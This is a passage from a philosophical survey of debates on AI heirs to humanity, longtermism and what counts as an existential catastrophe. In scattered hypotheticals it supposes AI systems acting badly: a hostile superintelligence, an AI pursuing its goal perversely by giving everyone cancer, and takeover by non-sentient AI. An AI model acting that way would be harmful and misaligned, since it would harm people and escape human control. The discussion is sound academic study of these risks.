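Lavazza and Vilaça avoid most of these difficulties by supposing that humanity is going to end anyway. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), they imagine an Earth that has become uninhabitable for carbon-based life, and propose preparing artificial heirs to outlast us. The heirs would be AI systems rather than uploads. Their makers would give them as much knowledge as possible, along with the better human dispositions, and leave out some of the selfishness and aggression that people inherit from evolution.

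Unlike Shiller, Lavazza and Vilaça consider extinction a tragedy and don't want to hasten it. Because the heirs they propose would displace nobody, their proposal requires only that a world with such heirs be better than a world without them, not that resources be scarce or that there be a duty to create the best possible lives. Finneron-Burns thinks intelligent life without humans is no better than extinction, and so would deny even that the world with heirs is better. Vilaça returned to the subject in 2026 in an exchange with Torres, *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*.

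The makers would have to decide which human dispositions are best. Lavazza and Vilaça admit that people disagree about this, and hope machine learning could make the selection more effective and less controversial. But somebody would still have to choose the data and define success, and people would disagree about those choices for the same reasons.

In a commentary on the article, Walter Glannon asked whether heirs who always decided correctly would lack a "freedom to fall", and whether they would really be superior to fallible humans. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that the heirs would not be infallible. The heirs would need some freedom to cope with a changing environment, so nobody could predict how they would treat one another, and they might fail to build a good society. Lavazza and Vilaça also concede that much better successors are not guaranteed, because their designers would have to rely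 on human concepts. This unpredictability makes the heirs less useful as insurance.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that the proposal accepts extinction too quickly, when people might do better to put the same effort into preventing it. He also acknowledges that relying on prevention alone could be irresponsible, since it might fail. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, answer that people can pursue both prevention and insurance. That is possible, but money spent on one is not available for the other.

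Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent and that an insurance programme would have an even chance of producing heirs whose future was half as valuable as humanity's. The programme would be worth 10 per cent × 50 per cent × 50 per cent, or 2.5 per cent of the value of humanity's future, the same as reducing the chance of extinction by 2.5 percentage points. If the heirs' future had no value, the programme would be worth nothing, and any reduction in the risk of extinction would be a better use of the money.

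Erler doubts that the insurance would help against a hostile superintelligence, which would probably compete with the heirs for computing resources. If friendly AI systems were powerful enough to stop it from interfering with the heirs, they could presumably also stop it from killing everyone. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that the superintelligence might itself be a fairly satisfactory successor. Erler considers this unlikely, because the usual scenario involves an unconscious tool that pursues its goal perversely, such as by giving everyone cancer to find a cure sooner. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that an AI built to save humanity could go wrong in the same way. This is true, but it doesn't favour building heirs instead. The proposal works best against disasters that kill humans but leave machines intact, such as a pandemic.

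### Successors without experience

Shiller assumes that the successors would be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça allow that theirs might not be, but argue that they could still have instrumental value as witnesses to what humans had done. These successors might also bring consciousness back, either by developing it in machines or by reproducing the natural processes that led to conscious life on Earth.

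An unconscious witness seems to preserve the past only as a library does. The possibility that consciousness would return is a more promising reason to value unconscious heirs. If they had a one-in-ten chance of producing a world of conscious beings with good lives, they would be worth a tenth of that world in expectation. They would then be valuable only for what they might produce.

Lavazza and Vilaça claim little more than this. They accept that a "zombie" AI, which acts as designed but has no consciousness, would not preserve the value that human beings have. They suggest that the heirs might instead be hybrids of computers and brain organoids, which are small laboratory-grown models of brain tissue. This proposal is poorly suited to a planet that can no longer support carbon-based life, because the organoids would need protection from the same conditions that killed humans.

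Erler considers whether unconscious successors could have lives that were good for them. On Parfit's view, survival depends on psychological continuity. If that is right, and beliefs, desires and memories can be defined by what they do, without reference to how they feel, a human could survive as an unconscious machine. And if well-being consists partly in satisfied desires, knowledge, virtue or relationships, that machine's existence might even be good for it.

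Erler finds these assumptions unpersuasive. He asks whether you would extend your life by a period in which you were as unaware as a sleepwalker, if it let you become a brilliant pianist or finish your novel, but nobody would ever consciously read it. He thinks few people would. The offer is unattractive partly because the novel would have no conscious readers. An author might well want a machine to finish her novel if people were going to enjoy it. Unconscious successors could therefore do valuable things for conscious beings, but it is much harder to see the value of a world that contained only unconscious successors.

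If it is good for a being to get what it wants, whether or not it feels anything, Bostrom's civilisation of unconscious machines might not be a failure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) mentions that digital minds might lack many conscious experiences but have strong desires. On the same view, the civilisation could be a disaster if most of its machines' desires went unsatisfied, even if nobody felt anything.

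If consciousness does matter, people would need to know whether their successors had it before leaving the world to them. Danaher proposes to infer it from behaviour. We cannot observe other people's experiences either, he argues, so the chance that artificial offspring feel nothing should worry us no more than the chance that future humans feel nothing. But behaviour is not our only evidence that other people are conscious, since they also share our kind of brain and our evolutionary history.

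Lavazza and Vilaça, in their reply to Glannon, cite a 2024 experiment in which Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues gave chatbots a personality questionnaire and tests of trust, fairness and cooperation. ChatGPT-4's responses closely resembled those of randomly sampled people. One would expect this from a system trained on vast amounts of human writing, whether or not it felt anything. Shiller sets a higher standard in his note on artificial consciousness, where he requires similar behaviour to result from similar cognitive processes. A machine that copied a brain neuron by neuron would meet this standard much more clearly than a chatbot that merely answered questions as people do.

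Recent research on digital minds often concerns how many there will be and how well they will live, rather than whether a particular machine is conscious. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked experts to suppose that the first digital mind, which by their definition must have subjective experience, would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to predict the overall welfare of digital minds ten years later. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5 and the mean 4.4. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses a less demanding definition and focuses on counting individuals.

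One in five of the experts surveyed expected the overall welfare to be negative. Their answers are a reason to doubt that the minds people actually build will resemble the ones Shiller describes. They do not refute him, because the experts were not judging creatures designed to have the best possible lives.

Uncertainty about consciousness also weakens the case for replacement itself. In the hypothetical comparison of outcomes H and S, a maximiser would still choose replacement if the chance that the successors are conscious were above about 16 per cent, assuming that unconscious ones have no welfare. If there were only as many successors as humans, the chance would have to be above 62.5 per cent. If the successors felt nothing, nobody would be left to discover the mistake. That alone would make Shiller's small human communities worth keeping, since their members could rebuild a larger human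 population if they found out in time.

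## Longtermism and the objections to its numbers and politics, 2020 to 2025

Comparing the value of building artificial heirs with that of preventing extinction requires knowing roughly how much preventing extinction is worth. Bostrom's estimate relied on a simple theory of value and a very long future. From 2020 onwards, other longtermists looked for reasons to prevent extinction that more people could accept, while critics questioned both the size of the estimates and whose vision of the future those estimates reflected.

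### Ord's foundations and the long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He attributed only about one in ten thousand to natural causes such as asteroids, and considered artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics the greatest dangers. He gave five kinds of reason for making it a priority to reduce the risk:

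- The future: nearly all the lives and achievements that are possible still lie ahead.
- The present: a catastrophe would kill people alive now or ruin their lives.
- The past: earlier generations passed on knowledge, institutions and unfinished projects, and a generation that let them perish would fail its forebears.
- Character: Ord compares humanity to an adolescent whose power has outgrown its prudence and patience. He thinks a civilisation as a whole can have such virtues or lack them.
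- Cosmic significance: if there is no other intelligent life, humans may be the only beings who can understand the universe or act for moral reasons.

Someone who agrees with Narveson about future people can accept every reason except the first. But the other four don't grow with the number of people who might live in the future, so they give much less support to the claim that reducing existential risk outranks everything else. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) similarly accept that duties between generations and civilisational virtues give many moral theories a reason to worry about extinction, but not a reason to think that the far future outweighs the present.

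Ord does not claim to know what the best future would be. He wants humanity first to reach "existential security", where the risk is low and stays low, and then to take its time over a "long reflection", deciding together what to do with its potential before trying to achieve it. In the meantime, he treats that potential as the whole set of futures open to humanity. People who disagree about whether posthumans should replace humanity could therefore cooperate on survival now and leave the irreversible decision for later.

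Cremer and Kemp doubt that the question can wait, because people need some idea of humanity's potential to recognise threats to it. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but someone who mainly values equality or virtue might not. Measures meant to bring security, such as surveillance or developing safer AI, also favour some values over others. A defender of Ord can answer that extinction closes off nearly every option, whatever turns out to be valuable, and Cremer and Kemp largely grant this. The long reflection is therefore a good reason to prevent extinction first, but it doesn't settle which surviving societies have lost their potential.

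### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins about 100 years from now. The decisions are how a society or a philanthropist should spend money that can go to any cause, and how a person should choose a career.

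One objection is that the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill respond by pointing to persistent states, which are conditions the world can be expected to remain in for an extremely long time once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. They argue that humanity's survival is another, as is rule by an artificial superintelligence that can copy itself and never dies. If the world may soon settle into one of these states, an action that changes their probabilities has lasting effects.

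They compare several ways of reducing risk against a benchmark of insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table shows their estimates of lives saved per $100 under three assumptions about the expected number of future people.

| $100 spent on | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
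| Strengthening healthcare against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making artificial superintelligence safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The lowest assumption about future population is ten billion people a century on Earth for a million years, with no digital minds. On that assumption, only the spending on AI does better than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI estimate. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that a billion dollars of careful spending would reduce that chance by a hundredth of its value. So the cautious version of the argument depends on one rather uncertain judgment. They add that if no current project were good enough, a society could pay for research into better ones, or invest its money until one appeared.

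They began with the total view for simplicity, but think they can do without several of its assumptions:

- Someone who dislikes risk has more reason to prevent catastrophes, not less.
- Someone with a person-affecting view may see no loss in extinction. But a future under a badly designed superintelligence could still contain a vast population, and making those lives better is good on most theories.
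- The same example works for a pessimist who thinks the future will be bad on balance, since it could still be less bad.

Their argument depends on the assumption that well-being matters equally whenever it occurs, because even a modest discount rate would undermine the argument. They also say the argument may depend on how one treats very small probabilities.

This defence relies heavily on the AI example. Different people would live under a good superintelligence and a bad one, so the two futures cannot be compared on the strictest person-affecting views. Greaves and MacAskill reject those views for that reason, much as Parfit did when he discussed the risky energy policy. They also think the population under a superintelligence might consist almost entirely of artificial minds, whose welfare would count if they had moral status. Their argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a human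 future to an equally good one without humans.

Greaves and Tarsney note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023) that the standard case for longtermism covers only a small set of risks and choices, and leaves open whether the far future should also guide most other decisions.

### What one safer century is worth

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written several critiques of longtermism, argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that if the danger is as high as Ord thought, reducing it is often less urgent rather than more. He accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument.

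Suppose every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of these chances multiplied by *v*, which equals *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is therefore worth four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

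Suppose someone halves this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent and leaves later risks as they are. If humanity survives this century, it gets the century's value, *v*, and a future worth 4*v*, for a total of 5*v*. The chance of survival rises by ten percentage points, so the gain is 0.5*v*. If the risk were 2 per cent in every century, halving this century's risk would raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point, but survival would be worth 50*v*, so the gain would again be 0.5*v*. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains *f* × *v*, so even removing it altogether gains only the value of one century.

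Removing one percentage point of risk is worth less if the risk is high, as pessimists believe, although it may also be easier. It is worth 0.05*v* if the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5*v* if it is 2 per cent. If every century has the same value, even halving the risk in this and every later century, from 20 to 10 per cent, is worth only 5*v*. Thorstad also considers what happens if later centuries are more valuable. If the hundredth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first, halving this century's 20 per cent risk gains 2.5*v*, and if value grows with the square of the number of centuries, it gains 22.5*v*. Growth makes a larger difference when risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to survive long enough to benefit from it.

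Preventing extinction is still important on these results, because with ten billion lives a century, 0.5*v* is five billion lives. But the results weaken the comparison with bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. With a constant risk of 20 per cent, survival is worth 50 billion lives, so if the catastrophe means extinction, the $100 saves 0.05 lives instead of 100. This is still twice as good as bednets, but strong longtermism requires a much larger margin. The pandemic spending would save about a hundred-thousandth of a life.

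### Is the present danger temporary?

Reducing risk this century is worth far more if the danger will soon pass. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth about 10,000*v*, so halving its risk gains about 1,000*v*, or 2,000 times as much as before. Thorstad calls this assumption of falling risk the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. The table applies his formula to halving a 20 per cent risk this century, for different lengths of the dangerous period and different levels of risk afterwards.

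| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10*v* | 8*v* | 4*v* | 2*v* | 0.6*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 0.1% | 100*v* | 80*v* | 41*v* | 14*v* | 2*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 0.01% | 1,000*v* | 800*v* | 410*v* | 135*v* | 15*v* | 0.5*v* |

Reducing existential risk has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to do almost anything to survive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well make the time as happy as possible.

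Longtermists who consider the present dangerous usually blame new technology. Since future technology will be more powerful still, Thorstad thinks they owe an explanation of why the risk should fall. He examines three:

- Humanity may become wiser. Ord hopes that it will grow in virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so if they cared about all of humanity instead of their own citizens, the stakes they recognised would grow at most twentyfold. The risk has to fall by much more than that.
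- Humanity may become richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that people will spend more on safety as extra consumption matters less to them, which could eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when longtermists mainly fear technology. Research into safety can also be dangerous. A device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it.
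- Humanity may settle other planets. This would protect it from asteroids and volcanoes, but a hostile superintelligence or an engineered virus could probably reach Mars. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but they are likely to be thousands of years away.

He sets aside a fourth explanation, that AI could end the danger by giving control to a single body able to manage every risk, as Bostrom hoped a singleton would. The omission is serious because this explanation fits best with Greaves and MacAskill's persistent states. A world under such control might be very safe but also very bad, so ending the danger would not guarantee a future worth having.

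A longtermist can also reply that even a small chance that the danger is temporary makes reducing it much more valuable. Suppose a person gives a 1 per cent chance to the scenario in which the risk falls to 0.01 per cent next century, and otherwise expects it to remain at 20 per cent. Halving this century's risk is then worth about 10*v* in expectation, which is 20 times its value if the risk is certain to stay constant. The safer scenario would contribute 0.5*v* or less only if the person gave it a chance of about one in 2,000 or lower. Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt that safety will come soon, but they hardly justify that much confidence that it won't.

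High risk also weakens Ord's argument from the value of the future, because humanity is less likely to survive long enough to enjoy it, but strengthens his argument from the danger to living people. Someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at 20 per cent could therefore regard preventing it as urgent without accepting any claim about the next million years. Thorstad allows that some projects may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today.

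### Three alleged mistakes

In a second paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad examines figures that longtermists had published. He argues that the first mistake is to confuse the risk over the whole future with the risk in one period. Bostrom had valued a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk at 100 million lives, but the future lives he counted will exist only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century must be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad's own figure is 1.6), roughly a hundred thousand times lower than many longtermists believe it is now. Nearly every later generation would have to help keep it that low, although each would bear only a tiny share of the harm from extinction.

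Thorstad calls Bostrom's claim misleading rather than strictly false, which seems right. If later centuries will be safe anyway, a small reduction in this century's risk does save as many lives in expectation as Bostrom said. But Bostrom left out the premise that later centuries will be safe, so this objection leads back to the dispute about the time of perils.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning the other dangers that remain after one has been reduced. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its original level. One of their three methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. They assumed that if humanity survived, it would last a million years on Earth. If humanity faces a total risk of 20 per cent a century, most of those years will never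 be lived, and the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises again to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1 per cent a century, it would be $1,800 to $5,000.

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health programmes is about $100 per year of life saved, so on these figures those programmes do far more good per dollar. But many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, and by that standard some of the corrected estimates still justify the spending. A longtermist would again question the assumption that the risk stays constant.

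The third mistake is to treat an estimate of how many people could live in the future as a prediction. Demographers expect the population to peak at no more than 11 or 12 billion by 2100 and then decline, because people in richer societies have fewer children. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if women eventually have 1.66 children on average, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Parfit's comparison of the two wars would still hold, since 20 billion is more than the number of people alive today, but the difference between the wars would be modest.

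Thorstad finds a similar problem in estimates that include the settlement of space. Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that expands at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a programme to reduce extinction risk does more good than an equally expensive health programme if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent a century. Thorstad assumes that settlers take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, which slows the expansion to a two-hundredth of the speed of light. The risk then has to be below 0.15 per cent a century for the extinction programme to do more good.

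Greaves and MacAskill had already partly answered this. They acknowledged that the population might fall, but pointed out that the expected number of future people matters here, not the most likely number. If someone thinks Geruso and Spears are 99 per cent likely to be right, but gives a 1 per cent chance to 10¹⁴ future people, the expected number is still about a trillion. It would take a strong argument to show that even a 1 per cent chance is too high, especially as conscious software could multiply without anybody wanting children.

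Thorstad recognises this last point. Designers could program digital minds to value expansion, which would make them much more likely than humans to fill the available space. He draws the uncomfortable conclusion that people who want a huge future population may have reason to focus on the development and safety of digital populations, even at the expense of future humans. He leaves readers to decide whether to accept this conclusion. Someone who mainly cares about humanity continuing might take it as a reason to stop judging futures by the number of lives they contain.

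### Vast values and tiny probabilities

Replies that appeal to a small chance of an enormous future face another objection. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a man who claims to be a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The man is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Cremer and Kemp think arguments about existential risk have the same structure when they treat any threat to an astronomical future, however speculative, as deserving attention because so much is at stake. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of something sufficiently good to a certain but moderate good.

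The chance that an action will prevent a catastrophe and the chance that the future will be vast may both be small, and they raise different problems. Greaves and MacAskill note that a one-in-a-billion credence in a civilisation that fills the solar system is enough to give 10¹⁸ expected lives. A person who finds this suspicious can use Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate instead, but the argument then depends on the figures for AI. The probability that a whole society could reduce the danger from AI, by contrast, may be no smaller than many probabilities that governments already take seriously.

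The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a threshold or a plausibility test could keep researchers from chasing fictional dangers. But a threshold has strange results when many people act together. In one of Greaves and MacAskill's illustrations, a billion dollars reduces the chance of an asteroid collision by one in 120,000, so a donor who gives $10,000 reduces it by one in 12 billion. If everybody ignored chances below one in a billion, 100,000 such donors would all keep their money, even though together they could do something they all considered worthwhile. One could apply the threshold to the group's combined effect instead, but the result would then depend heavily on who counts as part of the group.

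Rejecting fanaticism also raises a more general problem. Suppose someone starts with a certain benefit and can repeatedly exchange it for a prize a million times better, with a chance of winning that is 1 per cent lower each time (99 per cent, then about 98 per cent, and so on). Each exchange seems reasonable, but after about 2,300 of them the chance of winning is one in ten billion. Anyone who would refuse to trade the original benefit for that final gamble must either reject one of the exchanges, however much better the prize, or hold that each option is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Both positions are hard to accept, but many people would rather accept one of them than give up a certain benefit for a one-in-ten-billion chance.

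Longtermists don't have to defend fanaticism if the relevant probabilities are large enough. The 1 per cent credence that the danger is temporary is not tiny, but Bostrom's claim about a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is much harder to defend without fanaticism.

### Who decides what humanity's potential is?

Even if the numbers are right, somebody has to decide what makes a future valuable. Cremer and Kemp argue that research on existential risk has mostly followed a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They think few people hold all three views. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey by the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the members who responded were men. Yet these ideas have reached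 the United Nations and the British government, with money from a few very rich donors.

Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a fair, sustainable society that makes little technological progress. They also suspect that the approach makes it hard to consider giving up a dangerous technology, because doing so can look like a failure if humanity needs advanced technology to fulfil its potential. They complain that longtermists have usually recommended developing technologies in a safer order, without showing why this would be easier than banning the worst ones.

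They also worry about what governments might do in the name of survival. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give one person the power to launch its nuclear weapons and to keep much of its military planning secret from its citizens. One study of natural disasters found that more people died where governments used emergency powers more, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that such powers make people safer.

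Cremer and Kemp propose separating research on how humanity might die out from arguments about which futures are good, and letting a much wider range of people judge which risks are worth taking. They would also focus on *Homo sapiens*, whose members can say what they want, rather than on "Earth-originating intelligent life". Whether successors could fulfil humanity's potential would then be a separate moral question rather than one settled by definition.

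Longtermists have two good replies. First, an unpopular view may be correct, and Cremer and Kemp accept that representativeness does not show which values are right. Second, if the future is long, a vote among the living excludes nearly everyone the decision affects, so existing democracy is not neutral between generations. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, argue that the case for longtermism is stronger for institutions than for individuals, which suggests reforming democratic institutions to take account of later generations. Thorstad mentions citizens' assemblies and government commissioners for future people as examples. But someone would still have to speak for future people, and could easily attribute their own preferences to them.

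People agree more about extinction itself, which most participants in the survey by Coleman and colleagues called bad. A policy of preventing extinction could therefore have wide support, as long as it did not also commit people to settling space or becoming posthuman.

### Present injustice

Émile P. Torres and the philosopher Alice Crary object that longtermism makes present suffering seem unimportant. Torres once wrote about existential risk from within the field, and defined it at the time as a failure to use most of the cosmos's available energy to create what we value. In later essays, Torres argued that if so much is at stake, even enormous disasters look minor when humanity can recover from them, and almost any means of protecting the future can seem justified. Cremer and Kemp compare the danger to that of communism, which was used to justify dictatorship although Marx never intended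 this.

In *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023), Crary mainly argues that longtermists overlook the economic and political arrangements that produce suffering, because they try to judge the world from a detached standpoint and treat suffering as a quantity to compare. Some of those arrangements also create the dangers that longtermists fear. If she is right, people who took the future seriously would have to challenge these arrangements instead of relying on the wealth they generate.

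Some critics overstate how much longtermism neglects the near future. In the 2020 blog post *against longtermism*, vmasrani took an early version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper to mean that people should ignore the consequences of their actions over the next 100 to 1,000 years. In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill say only that people can do many times more good in the far future than in the near future, not that the good they can do in the near future is small. Their argument also covers only far-future benefits that people can achieve without net harm in the near future, which excludes most of the atrocities that Torres has in mind. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

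These replies only partly answer the objection. Money that goes to AI safety because it does more good per dollar does not go to bednets, however valuable bednets are. An action can also seriously harm some people without causing "net" harm, if others benefit enough. And if a country owes reparations to people it has wronged, it can't discharge that debt by doing more good for someone else. Comparing the benefits does not show that such a duty should be overridden.

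The objections about justice and about numbers support each other here. Thorstad points out that it is hard to insist on present duties if future lives can be saved for 14 cents each, a figure he derives from Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for early asteroid detection. If the corrected cost is thousands of dollars per life, putting justice first sacrifices much less future good. Longtermists could answer Crary more directly by investigating whether reforming the arrangements she criticises would reduce existential risk. If it would, their own principle gives them a reason to support those reforms.

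### Is it a failure to remain human?

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods make a related criticism of Bostrom's definitions in their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). Its first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, objects that his threshold for an existential disaster excludes genocide. Bostrom had said that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes of the past were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He had also pointed to a graph of world population on which the two world wars and the Holocaust are barely visible.

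Schuster and Woods reply that genocide is an attempt to remake humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human, so it could meet Bostrom's own condition of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who says that many Indigenous peoples have already endured what others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. Researchers who look only for unprecedented dangers may overlook what these peoples know about surviving such losses.

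Bostrom could answer that classifying by scope does not rank wrongs, just as distinguishing murder from genocide does not excuse murder. But he also uses the classification to decide where people should direct their limited altruism, so its omissions matter. The total view allows a larger population elsewhere to make up for the loss of a people, but on Adams's view, when a people's traditions disappear, part of humanity's shared project ends permanently even though the species goes on.

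Schuster and Woods are also astonished by the idea that humanity would fail by remaining human. Bostrom had sketched four possible futures for humanity (extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau and posthumanity), and they read him as considering only posthumanity a worthy aim. They recall that Picasso supposedly said "We have invented nothing" after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux. They argue that if people thousands of years ago could make art that still moves us, technological progress is a poor measure of how good human life can be.

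A defender of Bostrom can grant this and still think that better things are possible, since great art in the Stone Age does not show that longer lives or greater understanding would add nothing. But the example counts against assuming that a society has wasted its potential because its technology stopped advancing. If people decided, after centuries of long reflection, to remain human and not to develop technology any further, Ord could regard their decision as one way of fulfilling humanity's potential. The same outcome would count as permanent stagnation under Bostrom's definition.

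## Potential, expected value and futures of middling worth, 2023 to 2026

Ord and Bostrom could reach different verdicts on a humanity that chose to remain human partly because neither had defined potential precisely. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In passages that appear in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, another post for Convergence Analysis, he adds that very little of the potential can remain, but leaves that threshold vague. He also deliberately leaves open how the futures available to humanity determine its potential. Leaving this open makes no difference if a war kills everyone, but it matters for futures that are neither wonderful nor worthless, which may include many in which successors take humanity's place.

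### What potential could mean

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) tries to make the idea precise without tying it to our species. If other intelligent, sentient beings replaced *Homo sapiens*, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even a takeover by non-sentient AI need not be one, if the AI went on to create many other beings with good lives.

She considers three things that humanity's potential might be:

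- the value of the best future that is still possible
- the expected value of the future
- the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course of action open to it.

Greaves's test case is a global dictatorship that will probably last until humanity dies out, but that people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing. Suppose that the future had an expected value of 100 before the takeover, that life under the regime is worth no more than extinction, and that a successful revolt would restore all of that value. The takeover then reduces expected value from 100 to 1, but the best possible future is as good as before. If potential meant the value of the best possible future, humanity would have lost none of it. Greaves rejects this reading because she thinks the takeover should clearly count as an existential catastrophe.

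She also doubts that any good future ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. One could reply that only realistic possibilities count, but a possibility is realistic if it is probable enough, and expected value already accounts for probability.

Defining potential as the value of the future given humanity's best conduct fails for a different reason. Many catastrophes are catastrophic because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. Suppose the dictatorship would collapse if everyone stopped work on the same day, but fear will almost certainly prevent this. Under this definition, humanity's potential would be nearly intact, even though the people living under the regime have very little to hope for.

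Greaves concludes that we can still define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential, but that potential should be understood as expected value. An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. That value is the amount that would be lost if humanity immediately and painlessly died out. She suggests 90 per cent as the "large fraction", but considers 50 per cent reasonable too.

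This departs from ordinary usage, in which a gifted student who will never open a book still has potential. The Convergence Analysis post similarly distinguishes losing potential from keeping it and never using it well. On Greaves's account, if everyone could foresee that humanity would waste its opportunities, its potential was low from the start and no event destroyed it. Losses are also relative to what people could expect rather than to the best that could have happened, which greatly affects how one should judge a mediocre successor.

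Expected value also depends on whose probabilities one uses. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, and the people who were planning to overthrow it find out. Their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, but the catastrophe had already happened when the regime took over. Greaves gets this result by asking how the future would change if an event occurred, holding fixed whatever the event does not cause. The discovery did not make the dictatorship permanent, so it is only evidence of a catastrophe.

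Oddly, the loss need not last. In another of Greaves's cases, a sadist creates more tortured people this century than the total number expected to live after 2200, and then life returns to normal. Expected value could fall by as much as it would from extinction. She suggests adding a condition of permanence for anyone who wants to exclude such cases, although a victim might reasonably object that whether something counts as an existential catastrophe shouldn't depend on what happened afterwards.

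### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed a definition in terms of expected value. They considered a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Under Bostrom's definition, it is odd to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, but also odd to call it one if humanity later escapes, because the loss was not permanent. Their definition counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe whether or not humanity escapes. If the hope of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost. With the figures above, the second catastrophe destroys only about a hundredth as much value as the takeover did, so existential catastrophes can differ enormously in importance.

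An escape would be what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the origin of life as a probable example, and call the chance of an existential eucatastrophe "existential hope". Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a possible past case, and the settlement of space, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI as possible future ones.

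The concept gives people who favour posthuman futures another way to describe what they want. Bostrom had said that a permanent ban on changing human nature might be an existential catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that an enhanced humanity would have a future worth 100 and an unenhanced one a future worth 10. If enhancement has an even chance of happening, the expected value is 55, which a ban would reduce by 82 per cent and a guarantee of enhancement would raise by the same amount. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the expected value is 14.5, which a ban would reduce by 31 per cent and a guarantee would multiply almost sevenfold. Becoming posthuman could therefore be a eucatastrophe even if remaining human would not be a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that Bostrom's definition treats any failure to achieve a eucatastrophe as a catastrophe, because it compares humanity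 with the most optimistic future it could reach.

### Two ways to improve the future

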